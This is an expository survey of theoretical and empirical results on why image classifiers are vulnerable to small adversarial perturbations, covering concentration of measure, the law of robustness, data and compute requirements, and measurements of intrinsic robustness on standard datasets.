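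If a classifier's errors fill a cap around the pole, the cap can contain just 1% of the sphere's points and still be close to almost all the others. In high dimension n, the first coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so the cap consists of the points whose first coordinate is above about 2.33/√n. By symmetry, 99% of points have a first coordinate above about −2.33/√n, which puts them within about 4.65/√n of the cap. This distance is 0.21 for n = 500 and 0.08 for n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, while two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart. On a sphere in three dimensions, where a coordinate is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the same calculation gives 1.96, almost the full diameter.

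The sphere's 8% is close to the perturbation budgets that benchmarks use. For example, shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by about 6% of its length if its values have a root mean square of 0.5.

The isoperimetric inequality extends this result to errors that don't form a cap. In the plane, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area, so it gains the least area when it grows outward by a small distance. On a sphere, a cap gains the least. A cap is therefore the arrangement of errors that leaves a classifier least vulnerable, and errors in any other pattern that cover the same share of the sphere lie within the same distance of at least 99% of points.

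Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*), turned this geometry into a classification task. Their data lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in n dimensions, and a classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. They proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the upper tail of a normal distribution equals the error rate (2.33 for 1%). The attacker moves along the sphere, so the true label never changes and the two definitions of adversarial error agree.

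They then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD, restricted to the sphere, still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18, although the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its average distance to an error was close to the maximum the theorem allows, so a better architecture could not have made these networks much more robust without also reducing their error rates.

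A perfect classifier exists for this task because it only has to measure a point's length. One of the three designs has an ellipsoidal boundary with 500 coefficients, which must all lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training points, it learned all 500 correctly and had no adversarial examples. With a million points, most coefficients were wrong, but their effects cancelled on typical inputs. The estimated error rate was below one in ten billion, but an attacker could still find the errors.

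### Accuracy and robustness as allies

In Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues, high standard accuracy forces low robust accuracy. On the sphere, by contrast, a lower error rate allows more robustness, and a classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples. But robustness improves very slowly as the error rate falls. With n = 3,072 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all points lie within 0.042 of an error. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000, and doubling it again requires about one in 10²⁰.

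The sphere theorem therefore suggests that robustness is hard to achieve because the error rates of real classifiers, though low by ordinary standards, are still far too high. It gives no reason to expect that adversarial training must lower standard accuracy.

### From the sphere to other spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the proof from spheres to any space with strong concentration, using the exact-in-the-ball definition. Let α(b) be the largest share of probability that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half the probability. Suppose a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁).

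1. Assume, for contradiction, that at most half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Call the remaining inputs safe.
2. The safe inputs hold at least half of the probability, so all but a share α(b₁) of inputs lie within b₁ of a safe one.
3. The errors make up more than α(b₁), so at least one error lies within b₁ of a safe input. This contradicts the definition of "safe", so more than half of all inputs must lie within b₁ of an error.
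4. Those inputs are now a set holding more than half of the probability. A further move of b₂ therefore takes all but a share α(b₂) of inputs to an error.

In what mathematicians call a normal Lévy family, α(b) is at most $k_1 e^{-k_2 b^2 n}$ for two constants. If the error rate is r and the attacker wants to fail on at most a share γ of inputs, a budget just above

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/r)}{k_2 n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}{k_2 n}}$$

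is enough. (The published theorem puts both logarithms under one root, but its proof requires the sum.) The list of such families includes Gaussian distributions, the evenly filled cube and ball, and every distribution with independent coordinates if the attacker's cost is the number of coordinates changed.

In that last case, typical distances grow in proportion to n, so the sufficient change is of order √n instead of 1/√n. For strings of n random bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculated that flipping about 2.34√n bits raises the error rate from 1% to 99%, which is about 234 bits in a string of 10,000.

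*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extended the result to classes with log-concave distributions (those whose log-density is concave, such as Gaussians) and to some curved surfaces. If a class has a natural noise level σ and a classifier misclassifies a fraction r of it, ℓ2 changes slightly larger than σ√(2 ln(1/r)) are enough to make it misclassify most of the class. For r = 1%, this is about 3σ, regardless of the number of features.

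Dohmatob also states an ℓ∞ version, in which the change to each of p features is smaller by a factor of √p. This version cannot hold for every classifier, because if a classifier reads only one Gaussian feature, the attacker has to change that feature by an amount comparable to σ. Concentration theorems are much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks, which many benchmarks use.

### Theorems that also cover perfect classifiers

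Two other papers from 2018 do not start from errors at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used the constant-in-the-ball definition. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the space, the other labels fill at least half, and concentration puts nearly every point close to them. For images as points in a cube, with values from 0 to 1, a random member of the class is either misclassified or open to an ℓ2 attack of size ε with probability at least

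$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. (This exponent follows the paper's proof; the printed theorem has an extra factor of 2.) If U = 1, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of the class in any dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, that means moving each value by fewer than 5 of its 255 steps. A sparse attack works too, since rewriting 128 of the 3,072 values is enough for 99%.

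The guarantee depends heavily on U. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube covering half the range of each value, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, nearly half the diameter of the full cube.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth generator produces the images from d independent Gaussian numbers. Moving those numbers by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's label, regardless of the true label. If no label covers more than half of the images, a change of 2L is enough to alter the label of over 80% of them. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of at least √(d−1), so the change is small relative to the image when d is large and L is not. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers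 that rarely disagree must share many adversarial examples, which may explain why attacks transfer between networks.

| Result | Space and assumption about the data | Adversarial error | Sufficient ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points spread evenly on two concentric spheres | Exact-in-the-ball | Order 1/√n for a fixed error rate |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any normal Lévy family | Exact-in-the-ball | Order 1/√n when typical distances are near 1 |
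| Shafahi and colleagues | Sphere or cube, with a limit on each class's density | Constant-in-the-ball | Order 1/√n on the sphere; about 1 in a cube of diameter √n |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with d Gaussian inputs | Change from the classifier's own label | About 2L for images of length √d |

A theorem that covers perfect classifiers must also apply to people. Under its assumptions, a small change to nearly any image can produce one that truly belongs to another class. Fawzi and colleagues infer that if human vision is robust to small changes, a smooth generator with very many inputs cannot be the right model of natural images. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) supports this doubt with measurements that put the theoretical limit on robustness far above what the best classifiers of its time achieved.

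### Whether more pixels make the problem worse

The formulas seem to imply that larger images are easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks trained on the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those trained on the originals.

But the limit that applies to all classifiers does not get worse. A classifier can average each block back into one pixel, which shrinks the ℓ2 length of any change at least b-fold. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the change needed to fool every classifier grows exactly in proportion to b, as does the length of the image. As predicted, each doubling of the image's width, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, doubled the change that adversarially trained networks could withstand. The ordinary networks' extra fragility therefore came from their training.

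Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values and the same number of classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The team concluded that the variety of the images matters more than their dimension, because varied classes spread out more and have a lower U. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves particular networks, and some of the difference may again come from training.

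Enlarging digits adds no detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large photographs and AI-generated images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks to recognise seeds, foods, or the program that had generated an image. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per value that fooled it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels, this figure fell about sixfold for the most robust food networks and more than twentyfold for the most robust generated-image networks. For simple enlargements, the limit on this figure would have stayed constant.

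The concentration theorems cannot explain the fall. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class fills and found it so small that the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero. With their lowest estimate, the guarantee would apply only from a mean squared change of about 0.2, more than the average squared difference between two images of random noise. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Training may also contribute, as it did with the enlarged digits, because the number of training photographs stayed the same while the values per image grew 39-fold.

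They also proved that in high dimensions, forcing a particular wrong label requires only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, provided that every label covers a fixed minimum share of the cube. This theorem also assumes a limit on class density. In their tests on seeds, the average mean squared change for a chosen label was 3.8 times that for any wrong label at 64 pixels, and 2.3 times at 400. On the generated images, the ratio did not decline steadily.

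### Fragility from random weights

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, assumes nothing about the data and takes the network's weights to be random. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position of an image. Before training, these weights are typically random numbers with no preferred direction, so rotating the vector of values at every position in the same way does not change the probability of any output. With suitable activation functions, half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one. Rotations in high dimensions satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, so most of them are close to one that gives the opposite sign.

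Earlier theorems covered only fully connected networks, in which every input feeds every unit of the first layer. For such a network with 3,072 inputs, Daniely's formula guarantees with 95% probability that some change of about 20% of the input's length flips the output. For convolutional networks, the relevant dimension is the number of values at each position, which is only three for a colour image, so the theorem gives no useful bound on small changes to ordinary pictures. It also concerns untrained networks, and it proves that adversarial examples exist but gives no method for finding them. Still, it adds a possible source of fragility unrelated to how images are distributed, since some effects of the network's starting weights might survive training.

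## Theorems on the data, model size and computation that robustness requires

In several other theorems, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists but is hard to obtain. It may require more training images than anyone has collected, a larger network, or more computation than any computer could perform. More resources should reduce the loss of standard accuracy if a shortage of this kind causes it, but not if the data distribution itself does, as in Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues.

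### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked how many examples a learner needs when the data come from two Gaussian distributions centred on θ and −θ. Here θ is a d-dimensional vector of length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4). Each coordinate is mostly noise, but all d together identify the class almost perfectly.

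A learner can reach a standard error rate of at most 1% from one labelled example by multiplying the example by its label and using the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Robustness against ℓ∞ changes of up to ε requires more examples. Averaging about ε²√d examples, each multiplied by its label, is enough for ε up to 1/4, and no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d.

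To see why robustness requires extra examples, let d be 160,000, close to the number of values in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, with σ = 10 and ε = 0.25. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise, so their absolute values are large and the attack lowers the score a lot. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, which weakens the attack.

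| Examples averaged | Average absolute weight | Mean score before attack | Mean score after attack | Standard deviation of score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 160,000 | −161,000 | 40,000 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 160,000 | 14,000 | 18,000 | about 77% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 160,000 | 54,000 | 13,000 | over 99.9% |

Standard accuracy is above 99.9% in all three rows. Averaging n examples leaves noise of about σ/√n in the weights. Since σ grows as d^(1/4), n has to grow as √d to keep that noise constant.

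The lower bound applies to every algorithm because n examples give only limited information about θ. If θ is random, the best estimate of each of its coordinates after n examples is only about √n/σ in size. If ε is larger than all these estimates, the attacker can subtract the estimated class centre from every input. The training examples then no longer help to classify the inputs, and any classifier is right about half the time.

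In this model, the same averaging rule produces both the accurate classifier and the robust one, so the theorem can explain low robust accuracy but not a drop in standard accuracy.

The result also depends on the kind of noise. In a second model, which resembles Nakkiran's first construction, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for standard accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example for robustness too. MNIST digits are close to this case, and a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference.

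Schmidt and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in real images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images, although its standard accuracy was about 87%. They note that the bound might not apply to real images if the noise is smaller than in the theoretical model, or if the network's design already contains useful knowledge about images.

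### How correctly labelled examples can raise standard error

Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adding correctly labelled data can reduce accuracy, even though such data only rules out wrong classifiers. This can happen when a model has more weights than examples, so that many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Their model predicts a number from a weighted sum, and training selects the shortest weight vector that fits.

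Here is a small version of their example. The true weights are (1, 1, 0), and there is no noise.

1. The only ordinary training example is (1, 0, 0), whose correct value is 1. The shortest weights that fit it are (1, 0, 0).
2. Training now adds an altered copy, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Its correct value is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the change has preserved the label.
3. To fit both, the second and third weights must add up to 1. The shortest solution splits this evenly, which gives (1, ½, ½).

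The second weight's error has fallen from 1 to ½, but the third weight, which was correct, is now off by ½. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with variance 1 for the second and 10 for the third. The average squared error on ordinary inputs then rises from 1 to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. The altered copy raises this error whenever the third feature's variance is more than three times the second's. If both variances were 1, the error would fall to 0.5.

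The new weights do what robust training asks of them, because moving an input in the direction (−1, 1, 1) no longer changes the prediction. The damage comes from the rule for choosing among the remaining solutions. Minimising length treats all weights alike, but an error in the third costs ten times as much as an error in the second. For any data of this kind, the reduction in standard error from adding the altered points is

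$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v,$$

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, v is the part of the true weights that only the altered points reveal, and w is the part that remains unknown. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example they are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75.

Adding one more ordinary example, (0, 0, 1), whose correct value is 0, reverses the result. The two ordinary examples and the altered copy together determine all three weights, and the error is zero. Without the altered copy, the learner still chooses (1, 0, 0) and the error is still 1. In this account, the loss of accuracy comes from having too little data and disappears when data are plentiful.

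Unlabelled data can also remove the trade-off. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained model labels a large set of new inputs, and a second model then trains robustly on both the original and the newly labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in the noiseless linear case, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the second model's standard error is no higher than the first's, and its robust error is as low as its standard error.

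They also found that the accuracy cost on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the cost grow with more data, but the two results may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved that the cost can first grow with more data and then shrink to zero when the attacker is weak, but persists even with infinite data when the attacker is strong enough to alter the true answer.

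### The law of robustness

A network needs roughly as many parameters as there are training examples to fit arbitrary labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the ℓ2 length of the change in the input that produced it. A function with a small L cannot react strongly to a small attack. Leaving out constants and logarithms, any function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow has

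$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. With 50,000 parameters L must be about 55 or more, and an L of 1 takes about 150 million. The proof counts functions:

1. Let the labels be coin tosses between +1 and −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By concentration of measure, such a function is nearly constant over most of the space. It therefore takes at least one of the values +1 and −1 with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
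2. About half of the n labels have that value, so the function fits all the data with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. Among N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large.
4. A network with p weights of bounded size behaves like a collection of N functions with log N of about p. Unless p is at least about nd/L², a fit is very unlikely.

The bound is close to the best possible. A function that places a smooth bump at each training input, with height equal to that input's label, is smooth and fits all the training data with n(d+1) parameters. But this function only stores the training set and outputs zero elsewhere, so having nd parameters does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

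Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks and called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images. Assuming the digits vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, rather than 784, they estimated that robustness would require one million to ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to one billion. They suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

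The ImageNet figure is very uncertain. It uses 14 million images, the size of the full collection, and an effective dimension of roughly 2,000. With the usual 1.3 million training images it falls by a factor of ten. Bubeck and Sellke also mention a published estimate that ImageNet has an effective dimension of about 40, which would reduce the requirement to about 50 million parameters, fewer than the networks already had. (They warn that data confined to a small region can behave as if it had a higher dimension.)

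The law also rests on assumptions that may not hold. It requires noise in the labels, which Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpret as the hard cases in a dataset, and it does not apply if training stops before the model fits that noise. The data must also obey a concentration property, and the weights must be bounded, since Bubeck and Sellke built three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for two-layer ReLU networks without the bound on weights, up to one logarithmic factor. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the conditions on the data and allows several outputs, but still requires label noise. It also cites work by Bombari and colleagues on models with random features that remain fragile at every size, so extra parameters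 do not always help.

Classifiers need a different measure of smoothness, because multiplying a network's scores by a constant changes L without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that when a classifier fits its training data better than the best achievable error rate, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions, so a large average distance again requires about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew with the width of the network.

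No theorem yet links the law of robustness to robust accuracy on test images, a gap that Bubeck and Sellke call a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, tried to prove such a theorem for arbitrary data. Their general bound requires the Lipschitz constant L to grow as n^(1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had already established the same rate for ordinary fitting. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is no constraint in practice.

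### When fitting the training set is not enough

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved a much more pessimistic result in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. A network with about nd parameters can resist every attack on n well-separated training examples of dimension d, but low robust error on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in d. The exponential requirement can hold even if the two classes are well separated and a flat boundary divides them perfectly.

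In their construction, the inputs lie on a grid with K positions along each of d−1 axes. Every grid point has an arbitrary label, and the last coordinate reveals it by being slightly above or below one half. As in Nakkiran's second construction, an attacker can erase this clue, and the classifier must then encode the labels of all K^(d−1) grid points. With ten positions per axis and 13 dimensions, that is a trillion labels.

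If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface inside the larger space, the required network size is exponential in k instead of d. That would still be a severe requirement for images, but the proof depends on labels that follow no rule. Photographs of frogs resemble one another, so a network does not have to memorise a separate label for every possible image. The theorem does show that well-separated classes are not enough to guarantee that a network of reasonable size can be robust.

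### A robust classifier that no efficient learner can find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered four reasons why all known classifiers might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argued against the data explanation and proved that the computational explanation is possible.

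The two classes in their task differ only in a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. In all other directions, both are ordinary Gaussian noise. In each hidden direction, the classes take different values, but the averages of the first few powers of those values match. In the simplest version, the first class takes the values −1 and +1 equally often, and the second takes 0 two-thirds of the time and −1.73 and +1.73 one-sixth of the time each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, like a standard Gaussian. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 1 for the first class and 3 for the second. Distributions with more values can match as many of these averages as one likes, and adding a little noise makes them continuous.

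Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify the inputs robustly, because the two classes take values some distance apart in every one of them. In principle, about d examples are enough to identify the directions. The learner can test every candidate set of directions against the data and keep the one that works, and the number of examples this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the number of candidates is exponential in a power of d, so the search is computationally infeasible.

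Bubeck and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm exists in the statistical query model, where an algorithm has no access to individual examples and can only query the approximate average of any function over the data. Most standard learning methods, including gradient descent, fit this description. A single query can distinguish the classes for only a tiny fraction of the possible hidden directions, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries even if every answer is extremely precise.

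So far this task is hard for ordinary learning too. The last step makes ordinary learning easy by adding a coordinate like Nakkiran's, equal to 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. An attacker with a budget above ρ can erase this coordinate, leaving the classifier with only the hidden directions. An efficient learner that ignores this coordinate would do hardly better than guessing on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

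This result excludes only statistical query algorithms, but *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes a follow-up that covers all efficient algorithms under a cryptographic assumption. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) shows that hardness can also help the defender, using a problem whose adversarial examples exist but are hard for efficient attackers to find. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that their thesis depends on a similar result for natural data, which nobody has. One obstacle is the lack of an agreed description of natural images.

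### Predictions that experiments can check

The theorems predict different effects from more data, larger models and more computation. Some concern robust accuracy, some concern the standard accuracy lost by making a model robust, and only a few concern both.

| Result | Resource that grows | Robust accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, Theorem 2.1 | Any | Stays low if standard accuracy is very high | Persists |
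| Concentration theorems for imperfect classifiers | Any that lowers standard error | The limit rises, very slowly | No prediction |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Labelled examples | Keeps rising after standard accuracy has levelled off | No prediction |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Labelled or unlabelled examples | Rises | Shrinks to zero |
| Nakkiran | Parameters | Rises | Shrinks to zero in a large enough network |
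| Bubeck and Sellke | Parameters | Should improve up to about nd parameters, if smoothness carries over to test images | No prediction |
| Li and colleagues | Parameters | Becomes perfect on training images at about nd, but can stay low on test images | No prediction |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Computation | No gain from any feasible increase | Stays large |

Under the law of robustness, a network with a fixed number of parameters p must fit the data less smoothly as the number of training examples n grows, so a larger training set may add little robustness unless the network grows too. An experiment that adds only images or only parameters could therefore fail to show an improvement that would come from adding both.

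If the loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training shrinks as data, model size or computation grows, the data distribution cannot have forced the part that disappears. A loss that persists after a tenfold increase in resources is less informative, because the theorems give rates of growth with unknown constants, and another tenfold increase might remove the loss.

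## Whether real image datasets meet the theorems' assumptions

Some of the theorems' assumptions concern only the data, so they can be checked without training a network. Researchers have measured the distances between images of different classes and estimated how much robust error an attacker could force on the best possible classifier.

### Distances between classes

If all images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can never turn images from two classes into the same picture. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked this in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measured in the ℓ∞ norm. One of the four datasets, Restricted ImageNet, contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

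| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figure for SVHN leaves out three of its 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes differ by 54/255 in the colour value where they differ most, so the classes would stay separated at any budget below 27/255. The MNIST classes stay separated at a budget of 0.3, the larger one that Mądry and colleagues used.

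Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier is possible if any two possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker's budget is below r.

1. The classifier measures the distance from its input to each class, meaning to the nearest of all the inputs that the class can produce. It outputs the label of the nearest class.
2. For an unaltered input, the distance to its own class is zero and the distance to every other class is at least 2r.
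3. An attack changes each of these distances by less than r. The input's own class is then still less than r away, while every other class is more than r away, so the label stays the same.

This classifier has 100% standard and robust accuracy. It is also smooth, because its scores change no faster than the distances do.

The theorem covers every image the distribution can produce, including images missing from the datasets in the table. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that any closer pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible on those sets.

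A harder problem is that nobody can build this classifier from a training set, because it requires distances to images that nobody has photographed. Copying the label of the nearest training image instead can give the wrong answer. The table gives the distance from a test image to the nearest training image of a wrong class, but the nearest training image of the right class could be even farther away. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one colour value, and two photographs of cats can easily differ by more than 0.22 somewhere. Separated classes can therefore still be very hard to learn, as Li and colleagues' construction also showed.

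### How quickly a set of errors grows

The concentration theorems assume that nearly every input lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested this assumption by looking for a counterexample, a set that contains, say, 5% of all images but has few other images within ε of it. If such a set exists, a classifier that errs only inside it has a low robust error.

No search can cover every possible set, so for the ℓ∞ norm they considered only sets that consist of everything outside a limited number of boxes. Each box has a lower and an upper limit for every colour value.

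1. The program ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and keeps the ones in the densest parts of the data.
2. It sorts these into clusters and draws a box around each.
3. It treats all images outside the boxes as errors, and adjusts the number of images kept in step 1 until the errors make up the chosen share.
4. It counts how many test images are errors already or lie within ε of the error region.

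On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best set with 40 boxes contained 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% were either in it or could be moved into it by an attacker. Mahloujifar and colleagues also searched for a larger set, to compare more fairly with the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a standard error of 12.7%. For the larger set, the two figures were 14.22% and 29.21%, whereas the network misclassified 52.96% of images under attack. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the estimate under attack was 8.28%, against 10.70% for the network. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit set by concentration, and that concentration could not explain the gap on CIFAR-10.

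Both estimates were far too high. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. One half-space, for example, contains all images whose average brightness is below some threshold. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly the darkest 5% of images. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, and photographs differ in brightness by much more than that, so the attacker can move only the images just above the threshold into the error region.

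Their program tries the directions in which the images vary most and keeps the half-space that grows least. They first tested it on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where theory gives the exact answer. With a budget of one standard deviation per coordinate, a set holding half of the data must grow to at least 84.13%. The half-space search found a set that grew to 84.18%, while the search with boxes found none that stayed below 100%. On images, the two methods gave these results:

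| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Share of test images in the set, before and after the attack (boxes) | The same (half-spaces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

So the MNIST network was not close to the limit after all. The concentration theorems are stronger for the ℓ2 norm, but there too Mahloujifar and colleagues, using unions of balls, had found a set that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.49.

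Networks have improved a great deal since these estimates. The best recent CIFAR-10 model has a standard error of about 6.4% and a robust error of about 24.7% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network was 35 points above the first estimate of 18.13%, and the recent model is less than 7 points above it, so about four-fifths of that gap has closed. But the recent model is still about 18 points above the half-space estimate of 6.28%. Attacks add about 18 points to its standard error, and by the half-space estimate, concentration makes only about one of those points unavoidable.

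The searches can only overestimate how much concentration forces a set to grow under attack, because an untried set may grow more slowly. This strengthens the conclusion. A set that starts at 5.22% cannot shrink under attack, so the true minimum size after attack for such sets lies between 5.22% and roughly 6.28%. The program also tested its half-spaces on images it had not used in the search, so the estimate does not depend on memorising a sample.

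But a slow-growing set shows only that a robust classifier could exist, one that is right everywhere outside the half-space. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any training method could find it. The comparison also mixes two definitions of error, since the estimates use exact-in-the-ball error and the networks' scores use constant-in-the-ball error. If about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, this difference could account for a sizeable part of the remaining 18 points.

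### Where real classifiers make their errors

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the earlier estimates, including their own with Prescott, allow for very strange classifiers, such as one that errs only on the darkest images. For data from two Gaussian classes, they proved that the slowest-growing set of errors lies at the far end of one class, away from the other class, where inputs are easiest to classify. Trained classifiers err mostly on ambiguous inputs near the boundary between classes, and sets of errors there may grow faster.

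To measure ambiguity, they used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is

$$1 - (\text{share of people who chose the official label}) + (\text{largest share for any other label}).$$

If 70% of people call an image a cat, 20% call it a dog, and the official label is "cat", the image's uncertainty is 0.5. A value of 1 means that people chose another label as often as the official one, and 2 means that everybody chose the same other label. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The images that leading robust networks misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23.

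Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for slow-growing sets, but allowed only sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a classifier with 8% standard error at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this requirement lowered the highest possible robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. For a set holding about 5% of images, the requirement lowered the limit only from about 92% to about 91%.

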